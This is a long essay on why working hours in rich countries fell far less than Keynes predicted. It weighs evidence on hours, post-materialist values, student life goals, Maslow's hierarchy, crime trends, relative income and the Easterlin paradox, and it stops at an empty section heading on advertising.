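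Adults in rich countries work fewer hours on average than adults in poor ones, and about three-quarters of the difference arises because fewer of them have jobs. Shorter hours among those who work account for the rest. In services, for example, workers in poor countries work almost 14 hours a week more than workers in rich ones. But hours per worker rise between the poorest and middle-income countries before dropping in the rich ones.

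The relation between hours and income is weak, though. Bick and colleagues found that adults work about 0.15 percent fewer hours on average in a country with 1 percent more output per hour. If the same relation held over time, an eightfold rise in output per hour, the top of Keynes's range, would cut hours by about 27 percent. Going from a 48-hour week to a 15-hour one would require a cut of almost 70 percent.

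Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, found a similar rate in the historical record. Across countries and over time, hours fall by a little less than 0.5 percent a year, though the postwar United States is an exception. At 0.45 percent a year, a British week of 48 hours in 1931 would shrink to about 31 hours in a century and take roughly two and a half centuries to reach 15. If they are right, Keynes correctly predicted that hours would fall but greatly overestimated how fast, and many economists made the opposite mistake by building their models around the flat American hours of the postwar decades.

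### The educated now work longest

For most of history, the rich had more free time than other people. In Britain in 1974, working-age men with more education still did less paid work than men with less, about 37 hours a week against 41½, according to the time-use diaries Crafts uses. By 2014 the more educated men worked longer, 38.7 hours against 37.1.

In 1965, American men with and without education beyond high school had almost the same leisure, and both groups spent about 52 hours a week at work, including commuting and breaks. By 2003, less educated men had cut their paid work by 14 hours a week and more educated men by less than 9. Aguiar and Hurst found that after 1985 less educated men gained leisure while more educated men lost some. The falling share of less educated men with jobs accounts for less than half of this difference.

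Bick and colleagues found that in most countries better-paid workers work shorter hours than worse-paid ones, but that in the richest countries, including the United States, hours stay level or rise with pay. The link between higher pay and shorter hours therefore seems to disappear or reverse as countries grow rich.

Aguiar and Hurst found it puzzling that leisure grew over time as everyone got richer, yet in any recent year the highest earners have the least of it. The simple account that people buy more free time as they get richer fits only the change over time. The pattern within a single year also contradicts a common assumption behind the forecasts, that the well-off would be the first to work less. In middle age, the only group with plenty of spare time is the one most likely to have low pay or no job.

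Longer lives partly make up for this. Crafts estimates that a 20-year-old British man with a degree can expect 19 years of retirement, compared with less than 14 for one with no qualifications. Over a lifetime the graduate has about 40,000 more hours of leisure, even though he works longer before he retires.

### What hours reveal about motives

Boppart and Krusell prove that hours can decline slowly without any change in what people want. In their account, every generation has the same preferences, and the income effect of rising pay (richer people want more leisure) slightly outweighs the substitution effect (an hour off means giving up more pay). If hourly pay grows by 2 percent a year and hours fall by 0.45 percent a year, then by the time pay has doubled, a 40-hour week has become 34 hours and income is about 70 percent higher.

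A better test of whether rich societies have changed people's wants is whether their workers put in shorter hours than workers on the same pay elsewhere. Bick and colleagues pooled workers from all their core countries and compared hours with both the worker's own wage and the country's output per hour. The worker's wage mattered, and once they allowed for it, the country's wealth made little difference. People in poor countries appear to work long hours mainly because their pay is low. The result is weaker for women, for whom the country also mattered, and it leaves out people without paid jobs. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, the same three economists modeled how people choose their hours and concluded that income effects explain more of the difference between rich and poor countries than taxes do.

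Unchanged hours can also be misleading, because work has become more pleasant. By Friedman's figures, a quarter of American workers in 1870 were farmers and another fifth were farm labourers, while fewer than 5 percent were professionals or managers. Farming now employs about 1 percent of workers, and more than a third are professionals or managers. As Ramey and Francis suggest, the average office worker today probably enjoys work more than the average factory worker did in 1900. Some of today's workers would keep working even if they cared much less about the pay, so motives could have changed even though the working week has barely changed since 1970.

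## Did people come to care less about money?

Working hours are a poor guide to motives, so since the 1960s researchers have also asked people directly what they want. Two of the longest-running sets of surveys found different trends. West Europeans came to rank free speech and a say in decisions higher, and order and stable prices lower, roughly as Kahn and Wiener had forecast for rich societies. But American students became about twice as likely to say that being very well off was one of their main aims in life.

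### Inglehart's silent revolution

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart turned the old forecast into something that surveys could test. He combined the hypothesis that people care most about the needs they have not yet met with the hypothesis that they tend to keep for life the priorities they form when young. A woman who went hungry at fifteen would therefore still worry about security at sixty, however comfortable she had become, while her granddaughter, who had always been sure of having enough to eat, would care more about other things. Inglehart (2007) later attributed the shift in priorities partly to the welfare state, which reinforced the feeling that survival was secure.

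On this theory, growth changes a society's values slowly, mostly as the old die and the young grow up. Suppose a country has six adult generations of equal size, and 5 percent of the oldest put self-expression first. If that generation dies out over ten years and a new one arrives in which 25 percent do, the share among all adults rises by 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3 percentage points, without anyone changing their mind.

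Inglehart first called the two outlooks "acquisitive" and "post-bourgeois". By his 1977 book *The Silent Revolution*, he had renamed them "materialist" and "post-materialist". Post-materialism means ranking self-expression and quality of life above economic and physical security.

To measure post-materialism, interviewers read out four aims for the country and ask which two matter most. The aims are maintaining order, giving people more say in important government decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting freedom of speech. People who pick order and prices count as materialists, those who pick more say and free speech count as post-materialists, and those who pick any of the other four pairs count as mixed. If people chose at random, one-sixth would be materialist, one-sixth post-materialist and two-thirds mixed, so researchers usually look at the gap between the materialist and post-materialist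 shares.

In Inglehart's 1970 surveys of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than ten to one among people over 65, while the two groups were about equal in the generation born after the war. In 2008 Inglehart judged that the change he had predicted had happened. Materialists had outnumbered post-materialists by about four to one across western Europe in the early 1970s, but by 2006 the two groups were roughly equal in size.

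The change was uneven. Between the late 1970s and 1987, people's priorities in several democracies drifted only slightly, back towards materialism, and the differences between age groups narrowed. By 2006 the youngest Europeans, who had grown up with high unemployment, were hardly more post-materialist than the generations just before them.

In 2017 Inglehart and the political scientist Pippa Norris wrote of "the silent revolution in reverse". They argued that stagnant incomes and insecure jobs had made many people in rich countries feel less safe, and that this helped to explain the rise of authoritarian parties. Inglehart told critics who took any reversal as a refutation that he had never predicted a trend regardless of conditions, and that falling security should reverse it. That is a fair reply, but it means that rising output is not enough to change values. Incomes must reach people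 in a form that makes them feel secure, which depends on distribution. Researchers at the World Values Survey, which Inglehart founded, still take this view. According to Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy’s long-term, but fragile appeal*, they concluded from the survey's seventh round that everyone wants freedom of choice, but that people who grow up unsure of survival do not put it first.

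### What the four answers measure

Only one of the four aims is economic, and it is about prices. The political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt argued in 1991 that this distorts the trend. When inflation falls and unemployment rises, as happened in western Europe in the early 1980s, people worried about their jobs have no suitable answer. Some of them pick "more say" instead of "rising prices" and so score as more post-materialist without caring any less about their income. Clarke and other colleagues later ran experiments in Canada and Germany in which some people got an item about unemployment instead of prices. Many more of them were classed as materialists than among those who got the original list, and the team concluded that much of the shift since the early 1980s came from the wording.

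Inglehart answered that post-materialism had still risen significantly in all eight west European countries with two decades of data, after allowing for both inflation and unemployment. The gap between generations also supported him, because inflation in a given year hits old and young alike and so cannot easily explain why they answer so differently in the same survey. His reply is more convincing about the gap than about the size of the trend, because allowing for unemployment statistically does not show how people would have answered if the list had included jobs.

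Another objection is that young people may be less materialist only because they are young, and will change once they have mortgages and children. Inglehart could check this by following people born in the same years from one survey to the next. If ageing made people materialist, each generation's score should have fallen between 1970 and 2006. Instead, the scores dipped when inflation was high and then recovered, and the post-war generation did not become as materialist as its parents.

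This is good evidence, though it can't fully separate age from generation, because a person's age and the survey year determine their year of birth. If each decade ageing lowered every generation's score by five points and changing times raised it by five, the score would stay flat, as it would if neither effect existed. The young had also had more schooling than the old, which Inglehart accepted might explain part of the difference.

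*Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning* challenges Ronald Inglehart's idea that people's priorities are set in youth. It used a longer run of European surveys and found that each generation became more post-materialist over time, in step with prosperity. But this also makes wealth look more powerful, because a society's values could change without older generations dying first.

The more basic difficulty in testing the forecast that people will stop caring about money is that none of the four aims is about wanting to be rich. A pensioner on a fixed income may choose "fighting rising prices" without any love of money, and a banker chasing a bonus may sincerely choose free speech. The political scientist Scott Flanagan complained that the list mixed up how much people care about material goods with how much they value order over liberty. At best, the question measures whether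 people still worry about security, which is close to what Keynes called absolute needs.

Inglehart's later book *Culture Shift in Advanced Industrial Society* (1990) reported that post-materialists cared less than materialists about a good salary and a secure job, and more about interesting work and colleagues they liked. They also tended to earn less than materialists with similar schooling and family background. So post-materialists probably do strive somewhat less for income. But they were a minority in every country, and comparing them with materialists does not show that the average person became less interested in pay as post-materialists grew more numerous.

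### American students and money

Researchers have asked new American college students about money more directly, and for longer. Every autumn since 1966 they have given first-year students a list of life goals and asked how important each one is. *The American Freshman* (Eagan, Stolzenberg and colleagues, 2016), a report on the survey's first fifty years, says the list has stayed largely the same. Two of the goals are "being very well off financially" and "developing a meaningful philosophy of life". The table shows the percentage of students who called each of these essential or very important. The early figures and those for 2017 are from Demo Memo (2019), a blog on population statistics. The others are from three publications by the Higher Education Research Institute (HERI), which runs the survey: *2019 CIRP Freshman Survey*, *Data Tables TFS 2024* (2025) and *Data Tables TFS 2025* (2026).

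| Year | Very well off financially | Meaningful philosophy of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 (money), 1967 (philosophy) | 42 | 86 |
| 2017 | 82.5 | 48 |
| 2019 | 84.3 | 49.8 |
| 2024 | 86.6 | 47.2 |
| 2025 | 83.1 | 47.1 |

Most of the change came before 1990. By the late 1980s about three-quarters of students wanted to be very well off, and only about four in ten wanted a philosophy of life. The Daily Bruin (1997), the student newspaper at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported the shift in these two goals as the most notable change in the survey.

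The apparent fall in 2025 probably means little. Fewer colleges now take part, so HERI no longer weights the answers to represent all American students. At private non-religious four-year colleges, the share wanting to be very well off dropped from 86.1 percent to 74 percent in a single year. A change in which colleges took part is a much more likely explanation than such a fast change in what students want.

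The students of 1966 were more often white, male and from comfortable families, so some of the long rise might come from changes in who goes to college. *Understanding the Entering Class of 2025* (Soler, Stolzenberg and Napier, 2026) reports answers to a related question, whether making more money was a very important reason for going to college. It was for 78.9 percent of students whose parents had not been to college and 71 percent of the others, and for 80.1 percent of Black students and 68.7 percent of white ones. Even if a class had changed entirely from one group to the other, gaps of this size, about 8 and 11 points, could not produce a rise of about 40 points.

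A better partial explanation is that the mix of students changed. As a degree became the normal way into well-paid work, more of the young people who wanted that kind of work enrolled, including some who would once have gone straight into a factory or a family business. New students' answers would then shift even if young people as a whole stayed the same. This fits a slow rise over decades, though probably not one so large.

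Students could call every goal essential, so they did not have to choose between money and meaning. In 2025 the two percentages add up to 130, so at least 30 percent of students wanted both. Over three-quarters also wanted to help others in difficulty, and raising a family was almost exactly as popular in 2017 as in 1969. The answers also don't show why a student wants to be well off. Some may want the standing, but others may be thinking of rent, medical bills and the cost of the degree. Sarah Parrott, one of the survey's researchers, told the Daily Bruin that because medicine and business both paid well, students were choosing medicine for the prestige that television had given it.

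Still, the record is hard to reconcile with Inglehart's theory. Students who started college in 1987 were born around 1969, in a much richer country than students who started in 1967 and were born around 1949. If secure childhoods made people care less about money, the later students should have cared less. Inglehart could answer that the inflation and layoffs of the 1970s made childhood feel less secure, and median family income did almost stop growing after 1973. But students in 2019 had grown up in a country about twice as rich per person as it was in the 1960s, and 84 percent of them listed being very well off among their main goals.

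### Maslow's hierarchy

Many of these forecasts rest on an idea that the American psychologist Abraham Maslow published in 1943. Maslow ordered human needs from food and sleep through safety, love and belonging, and esteem to self-actualization, his term for the wish to become everything one can be. He thought people mostly attend to the lowest need they have not met, and that once they have largely met it, the next one motivates them instead. Inglehart drew on Maslow for the hypothesis about unmet needs, and Keynes had earlier made a similar assumption about absolute needs.

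Maslow thought people could move on to a higher need before they had completely satisfied a lower one. He guessed that the average American had met 85 percent of their bodily needs, 70 percent of their need for safety and 10 percent of their need for self-actualization. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to test, because nearly any mixture of wants fits it.

Louis Tay and Ed Diener, psychologists at the University of Illinois, published the largest test of Maslow's theory in 2011. Diener said that students learned the theory but rarely heard of any research behind it, according to the university. The two used data from the Gallup World Poll. Between 2005 and 2010, Gallup had asked people in 155 countries whether they had enough food, shelter and money, felt safe, had people to count on, felt respected, and could use their skills and run their own lives. Gallup also asked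 how they felt and how they rated their lives. Tay and Diener had enough data for 123 countries.

Tay and Diener found that people who had met more of their needs were happier in every region of the world. Food, shelter and money mattered most to how people rated their lives overall, while friendship and respect mattered most to whether they felt good from day to day. People tended to meet the basic needs first, roughly in Maslow's order, but those who had met any one need tended to be happier whether or not they had met the others. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people could have good relationships and fulfil themselves even when they lacked enough food or safety.

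So friendship and respect matter to poor people even before they are secure, which weakens the picture of a society moving from one kind of want to the next. Tay and Diener measured which needs people had met and how happy they were, not what people were striving for. Their study therefore could not show whether a satisfied need stops driving people, the step that forecasts about abundance depend on most. An earlier review by Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell, from 1976, examined studies that followed employees over time and found little sign that satisfying one need made the next one stronger.

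Maslow's theory does not predict that people in a rich society will lose interest in money. It holds that people seek esteem once they have food, safety and belonging, and in most societies a high income is one of the most common ways to win esteem. A country that had just met everyone's basic needs might well have more status-seeking than before. Bellamy and Godwin both allowed for this, and expected people to win esteem in other ways.

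### Crime amidst plenty

Many utopian writers also thought that plenty would nearly abolish crime, reasoning that people steal because they are poor. Bellamy's Dr Leete says that nineteen-twentieths of the crime of the 1880s came from inequality in what people owned, and that Boston in 2000 has no jails. This prediction is about behaviour rather than stated values, so part of it can be checked against police records.

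Crime rose sharply in the United States in the 1960s, even though the country looked like a good place for the prediction to come true. Output per head grew by about a third between 1960 and 1970, the share of Americans in poverty fell from 22 percent to 13 percent, and income inequality was close to its lowest level on record. Over the same period, the FBI's rate of violent crime more than doubled, from 161 to 364 offences per 100,000 people. Property crime also doubled, and robbery nearly tripled. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, opened *Thinking About Crime* (1975) with a chapter on this rise, titled "Crime Amidst Plenty".

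Some of the recorded rise came from victims reporting more crimes and police forces recording them better. But murders are less likely to go unrecorded, and the murder rate rose from 5.1 per 100,000 in 1960 to 7.9 in 1970. The post-war baby boom had also produced an unusually large number of young men, who commit most crime. Wilson thought the baby boom explained part of the increase but far from all of it.

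The sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued in 1979 that prosperity had made crime easier. More women had paid jobs and more families took holidays, so more houses stood empty. Households also owned more things worth stealing, and these were easier to carry. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. On this account, burglary could have risen without burglars becoming any poorer or greedier.

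Crime then fell sharply. The violent crime rate peaked at 758 per 100,000 people in 1991 and was 359 in 2024, while property crime was almost back to its 1960 level. Affluence is unlikely to either cause or reduce crime, because crime rose and then fell as people grew richer, and it kept falling through the recession after 2007. Researchers have credited the decline to more police, longer prison sentences, the end of the crack epidemic and other factors, but they still disagree about how much each contributed.

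The American murder rate was 5.0 per 100,000 people in 2024, almost the same as in 1960, even though the country had become more than three times as rich per head. This is strong evidence against the claim that growth by itself ends crime. It is weaker evidence against Bellamy, who wanted equal incomes as well as plenty, although the near-record income equality of the late 1960s did not support his theory.

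### The values that did change

Attitudes to other people's lives changed much more than attitudes to money. The share of Americans who told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4 percent in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021. The share who thought it better for men to earn and women to look after the home fell from about two-thirds in 1977 to about a quarter in 2018. Students who want to be very well off share the new views. In 2019, 84 percent of the students HERI surveyed wanted to be very well off, and 90.5 percent thought gay and lesbian people should be allowed to adopt children.

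Europeans have changed in a similar way. Futuribles' *Changes in Values in Europe* describes a rise in individualization (wanting to decide for oneself how to live) and a fall in individualism (putting one's own interests first) over four decades of the European Values Study, which covers more than thirty countries. It also describes some divisions between east and west.

Christian Welzel, a German political scientist who worked closely with Inglehart, tried to explain these changes in *Freedom Rising* (2013). He combined twelve questions from the World Values Survey into an index of what he called emancipative values. The questions cover whether children should learn independence rather than obedience, whether women should have the same chances as men, whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable, and whether ordinary people should have a say in public affairs. He found that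 people in richer and better-educated societies scored higher, and that in most parts of the world younger generations scored higher than older ones.

Welzel argues that freedom becomes more useful as people gain money, education and contact with others. A farm worker who can't read and has never left the village has little use for a free press or a choice of careers, while a graduate with savings can benefit from both. As these freedoms become more useful, people come to value them and, later, to demand the rights that protect them. This differs from the theory that abundance makes people care less about money, because some people want to use their greater freedom to get rich.

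The case that wealth caused these changes is reasonable but incomplete. Rich countries also have more education, bigger cities, smaller families and better contraception, and a comparison between countries can't easily separate the effects of these from the effect of wealth. Qatar and Kuwait are among the richest countries in the world per person, but people there hold much more conservative views on women and homosexuality than western Europeans do. Perhaps schooling and skilled work change values in a way that oil money does not, in which case wealth alone would not be the cause. American support for same-sex marriage also rose much too fast for economic growth in that period to explain, from 27 percent in 1996 to about 70 percent in the 2020s. Inglehart's answer was that security builds up tolerance for decades before opinion shifts suddenly, which is plausible but would fit almost any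 delay.

The best evidence on money itself comes from a study by the economists Maria Cotofan, Lea Cassar, Robert Dur and Stephan Meier. They compared Americans who had been young adults in different regions and decades since the 1920s, and so in better or worse economic times. People who came of age in a recession gave more priority to income in a job for the rest of their lives, and people who came of age in a boom cared more about whether the work was meaningful. This supports Inglehart's claim that early conditions have a lasting effect, and because everyone in the study was American, national differences in religion or law cannot explain the result. But the study relies on rises and falls in regional income. If people are shaped by whether times are good compared with what they are used to, a society that stayed rich for a century might produce generations that cared about pay as much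 as their grandparents did.

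## Why did wants keep growing?

Most people in rich countries work far longer than they would need to if they lived as people did in 1930. Economists have offered at least seven explanations. Three are mainly about the terms on which people earn: the pay lost by taking an hour off, who received the gains from growth, and which hours employers offer. If these are right, people may love money about as much as their grandparents did. The other four are about wants, which may keep growing because of new goods, other people's spending, work itself or advertising. The difference matters for the forecasts because a society could change its employment rules or its distribution of income, but growth can't satisfy a want that grows as fast as income.

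### Leisure became more expensive

In *Why Do We Work More than Keynes Expected?*, Richard Freeman argues that Keynes underrated how strongly pay induces even comfortable people to work. Freeman writes that Keynes assumed the income effect of rising pay would easily outweigh the substitution effect, and that most economists agreed until late in the twentieth century. But an article Lionel Robbins published in 1930 had already shown that higher hourly pay pulls working hours in both directions, according to a passage by Becker and Rayo that Econlib quotes.

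Later estimates suggest that the two effects nearly cancel. In 2011 the economist Michael Keane reviewed studies of men's working hours. On average, a 1 percent rise in hourly pay raised hours by about 0.3 percent through the substitution effect and lowered them by about 0.25 percent through the income effect. At those rates, doubling a man's pay would lengthen a 40-hour week by less than two hours. But the studies disagree widely, and most cover a few decades in one country. Over a century and many countries, the income effect seems slightly stronger, which is why hours have drifted down.

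The substitution effect is clearest among married women. Their husbands' rising incomes gave them a reason to do less paid work, but their own rising wages gave them a stronger reason to do more. Freeman calculates that hours of paid work per American adult rose by about 10 percent between 1970 and 2005, almost entirely because more adults had jobs.

Bell and Freeman argued that unequal pay adds to this pull. In 2004, 10.2 million Americans took work home from their jobs without extra pay, for an average of 6.8 hours a week. Freeman thinks this improved their chances of winning a promotion or surviving the next round of layoffs.

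This explanation fits the highly paid much better than it fits the average American worker. Friedman reports that the average hourly wage of nonsupervisory workers rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, in 2013 dollars. An hour off therefore meant giving up much more pay, yet the working week got shorter. By 2013 the wage had slipped to $20.13, so an hour off meant giving up slightly less pay, but the week had stopped shrinking.

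The explanation also assumes that people still have a use for more money, which the forecasters thought would stop being true. Someone who had enough would take the afternoon off whether it cost 20 dollars in lost pay or 200. So the price of leisure helps explain how people divide their gains between money and time, but not why more money is still worth having after a sevenfold rise in output per head.

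### Most people got little of the gain

Friedman thinks most Americans never had the choice Keynes described. Part of the growth in output did not reach households. Replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment took just under 10 percent of American output in 1929 and just under 16 percent in 2013, and military spending rose from about 1 percent to almost 5. Widening inequality mattered more. The typical family's income nearly stopped growing in the early 1970s, just when the working week stopped shrinking.

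The best evidence for this account is that timing, which Friedman also uses against rival explanations for why the week stopped shrinking. More pleasant jobs don't explain it well, because Americans had already been moving from farms to offices for a century. Nor do rigid customs, since the full-time week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 39 in 1970, and nobody has explained why customs would have suddenly hardened. The European record also supports Friedman's account, since French and German hours kept falling until 2000 and inequality widened less there than in the United States.

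Median family income still grew by 0.6 percent a year from 1973 to 2007, though, and standard theory predicts that people would have used some of that gain to work shorter hours. Friedman accepts this, and turns to habit and people's comparisons with one another to explain why they didn't. Median family income before tax may also overstate the stagnation. The Congressional Budget Office counts taxes and benefits and adjusts for household size, and by its figures the incomes of households in the middle of the distribution grew by more than half between 1979 and 2019.

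Friedman's account is probably a good one for the typical American worker since 1973, and it needs no change in anyone's motives, but it also fits high earners poorly. If stalled incomes kept people at work, the people whose incomes did not stall should have cut their hours. Instead, educated and highly paid Americans now work longer than everyone else.

### Employers and laws set the hours

Many American employers provide health insurance, which gives them a reason to refuse requests for shorter hours at lower pay. Suppose insurance costs a firm 15,000 dollars a year per employee, regardless of hours. Insuring one person who works 40 hours a week costs 15,000 dollars, while insuring two people who work 20 hours each costs 30,000 for the same amount of work. Firms also pay for recruitment and training per person rather than per hour. Such a firm will prefer fewer people working longer, even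 if all of them would happily give up some pay for more free time.

Unions and laws can shorten working hours, as they have in much of Europe, but only within limits. IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, had led the campaign for shorter hours, and its members at Volkswagen worked a 29-hour week. According to Freeman, the union agreed in 2006 to extend this to 33 or 34 hours with no extra pay. In return, the company promised to keep investing in its German plants instead of moving production to countries with lower wages. These workers had chosen time over money, but they had to give up some of that time to keep their jobs.

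In most rich countries the self-employed work longer on average than employees, although they should work less if employers were the main obstacle to shorter hours. The comparison isn't a clean test, because some of the self-employed are probably struggling to get by and others may be people who like work. Still, it suggests that many people would not choose a fifteen-hour week if the choice were entirely theirs. Rules about hours are most useful for explaining why Germans and Americans work different amounts.

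### New goods, and leisure that costs money

People in 1930 could not want antibiotics, cheap flights or mobile phones, because nobody was selling them yet. Friedman describes a classroom exercise in which students look through the 1902 Sears mail-order catalogue. They then choose between a sum of money they can spend only on goods from that catalogue and a smaller sum, adjusted for inflation, that they can spend on anything for sale today. Anyone who takes the smaller sum shows that part of what growth has brought them is new goods rather than more of the old ones. Keynes imagined people satisfying a fairly fixed list of needs, but new goods kept adding to the list.

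Some new goods also become hard to do without. In 1930, when nearly half of American households had a telephone, a family could manage without one. Once almost everyone has a telephone, schools, employers and friends assume that everyone does, and a family without one is cut off. Friedman makes the same point about cars. Builders laid out American suburbs for people who drive, so a household there needs a car just to shop and get to work. In these cases people may want only what their grandparents wanted, such as a job and some friends, but have to spend more to get it, which is closer to a constraint than a motive.

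The Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued in *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970) that people need time to enjoy what they buy, although economists usually treat leisure as an alternative to consumption. Growth gives people more goods but no more hours. In a passage that *A Book in Five Minutes* quotes, Linder wrote that hopes of a cultural flowering had ignored "the increasing scarcity of time", and that affluence was therefore only partial.

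One explanation is that economic growth makes people busier in their free time and gives them new reasons to earn, because higher pay makes each hour away from work more expensive. Someone who earns 20 dollars an hour might be choosing between a home-cooked dinner with friends and a restaurant meal. The dinner at home takes two hours and 10 dollars of food, so it costs 50 dollars including lost pay. The restaurant meal takes one hour and 35 dollars, for a total of 55. If pay doubles to 40 dollars an hour, the dinner at home costs 90 dollars and the restaurant meal 75. The person now prefers the more hurried evening, for which they need more money.

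Marginal Revolution's *The Harried Leisure Class* (2023) gives present-day examples such as fast food, films on demand instead of plays, and the habit of eating while watching or exercising while listening. It also notes that an Amazon search for "time management" returns more than 10,000 results. Daniel Hamermesh and Jungmin Lee found stronger evidence in surveys from several countries, where people in higher-earning households complained more about lack of time even when they worked the same hours.

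Television is hard to reconcile with Linder's theory. Americans spend about half their leisure watching it, and an hour of it costs almost nothing. If the rising value of time pushed people towards leisure that uses more goods per hour, television's share should have fallen as they grew richer. The theory seems to fit busy professionals, who do pay to avoid slow activities, better than it fits the way most people spend their evenings.

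### Keeping up, and getting ahead

Keynes conceded that people might never satisfy relative needs, and Fred Hirsch later showed how people could compete for scarce things without wishing to feel superior. An example shows why this could keep a whole society at work. Ann and Ben earn the same hourly pay and both want the only house with a view of the sea, which will go to whoever can pay more. The house is worth 30 points to each, and the leisure they would lose by working an extra ten hours a week is worth 10. If both work 40 hours, each has an even chance of the house, worth 15 points. If only Ann works 50 hours, she gets the house and ends up with 20 points, and Ben gets nothing. If both work 50, each again has an even chance but has lost the leisure, and ends up with 5.

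Ann is better off working 50 hours whatever Ben does, and the same is true of Ben. So both work 50 hours and get 5 points each instead of the 15 they could have had. Neither gets ahead of the other, and their extra earnings go to the seller of the house. Either of them would lose the house by cutting back alone, but both would gain from a rule that limited everyone to 40 hours. Robert Frank uses similar reasoning to argue for a tax on high spending, which would reduce the incentive to compete in this way.

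This happens only if people care more about their relative position in income than in leisure. If Ann and Ben competed just as hard over who had the longer holidays, the two kinds of competition would push in opposite directions. In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, teachers and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they earned $50,000 and others earned $25,000. In the other, they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half chose the world in which they were poorer but ahead of others. Fewer than one in five made the equivalent choice about weeks of holiday.

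That is the pattern the theory requires, but the answers come from people at one university imagining worlds they would never live in. Some may also have reasonably worried that if everyone else earned $200,000, other people would get the good houses and schools. Their answers would then reflect concern about scarce goods rather than a desire to be richer than others.

In 2005, Erzo Luttmer tested whether having richer neighbours makes people less happy. He matched about 10,000 Americans' survey answers about their happiness to average earnings in their local area, which usually had at least 100,000 residents. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours said they were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced reported happiness roughly as much as a similar-sized fall in the person's own income. Higher prices in richer areas could explain some of this. But the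 effect was stronger among people who spent more time with their neighbours, and higher prices would hurt people regardless of how much they socialised.

Luttmer measured how people felt, and his results don't show that anyone worked longer because of their neighbours. Other studies also find that comparison matters, but they differ on how much. Grimes and Reinhardt (2018), in *Relative Income and Subjective Wellbeing*, conclude that life satisfaction depends on both people's own income and how it compares with others', and that comparisons with similar people in the same country usually matter most.

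### The Easterlin dispute

If income mattered only through comparison, growth would leave a country no happier, because everyone's relative position would stay the same. In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin found that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer, even though richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. One common explanation, which Clark, Frijters and Shields give in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, is that people care about how their income compares with others'. The other is adaptation, meaning that people get used to what they have and raise their standards.

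Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the finding itself in 2008. After reviewing all the survey data they could find, they concluded that life satisfaction does rise with national income. *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox Again*, which Wolfers wrote for Brookings, points out that Easterlin's early papers had only failed to show a relation between growth and happiness in limited data, which did not prove that the two were unrelated.

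*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) uses surveys from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019, in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. Doubling a person's income was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points. In poor countries, growth over time was associated with clearly higher scores. In rich countries, the effect was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the estimate allows for anything from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.8 when national income doubles.

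O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, objects to using raw yearly figures, which Oparina and colleagues rely on. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so it can correlate with growth in yearly figures even if it does not rise in the long run. O'Connor wants researchers to compare long-run trends across many countries, and does not accept that poor countries are an exception. Nigeria's output per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while its average life satisfaction fell.

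O'Connor, who worked with Easterlin, adds that even the largest effect the two of them estimated would be tiny, since a country would need an extra percentage point of growth every year for about a century to gain one point of happiness. But that country would end the century about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. By Oparina and colleagues' figures, a person 2.7 times as rich as another scores only about 0.4 points higher, so a one-point gain would be larger than the difference between richer and poorer people suggests. O'Connor and Easterlin's other estimates are lower, but the comparison shows that part of the disagreement is over what counts as a small effect.

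Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, question whether ladder ratings from different years can be compared directly. Suppose a woman puts herself on step 6 in both 1959 and 1964, but in 1964 says she was on step 5 five years earlier. Easterlin would say she misremembers, and that her standards rose with her income, leaving her no more satisfied. Prati and Senik suggest she may remember her old life well enough but now rate it on a stricter scale, because the best life she can imagine has improved. In that case, she has moved up a step. Applying this correction to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, they find that wellbeing rose substantially, roughly in line with output per head.

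They admit that no study has managed to separate higher standards from stricter grading of one's own life, and their correction depends on how well people remember. But uncorrected scores do miss important changes in people's lives. Ukrainians gave their lives about the same average score in 2023, under Russian invasion, as they had in 2018.

If standards rise with income, people's wants grow because each gain wears off, and the race between Ann and Ben is a fair picture of economic life. If people only grade more strictly, their extra income has benefited them, and wanting more of it is less foolish than the critics of growth suppose. Luttmer's findings on neighbours show that comparison matters to some degree, but the 2026 papers leave open whether it cancels most of the benefit of growth in rich countries or only a little.

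### Work for its own sake

Keynes thought fifteen hours of work a week would satisfy people's need to be busy, but that may be too few. Freeman points out that losing a job makes people unhappier than the lost income can explain, and that many people do unpaid volunteer work. If work gives people purpose and company, long hours are weak evidence of a love of money, because people could have stopped caring much about wealth and still work them. This explanation is the most favourable to the old forecasts about motives.

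Freeman acknowledges a limit to the argument. The early hours of the week may be better than leisure even without pay, but by the time a person decides to stop, an hour of work, apart from the wage, must be worth less to them than an hour off. Enjoyment can therefore explain why people would want a job in a world of plenty, and why they might want to work twenty or twenty-five hours a week instead of fifteen. It is a weaker explanation for the last hours of a forty-hour week, which most people work for the pay.

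How much people say they enjoy work depends on how researchers ask. Americans in the 1985 survey that Ramey and Francis used rated it 7 out of 10. Alex Bryson and George MacKerron used a phone app to ask tens of thousands of British volunteers, at random moments, what they were doing and how they felt. Of forty activities, only being ill in bed ranked below paid work. People may value having a job while disliking much of the time they spend on it.

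### Advertising

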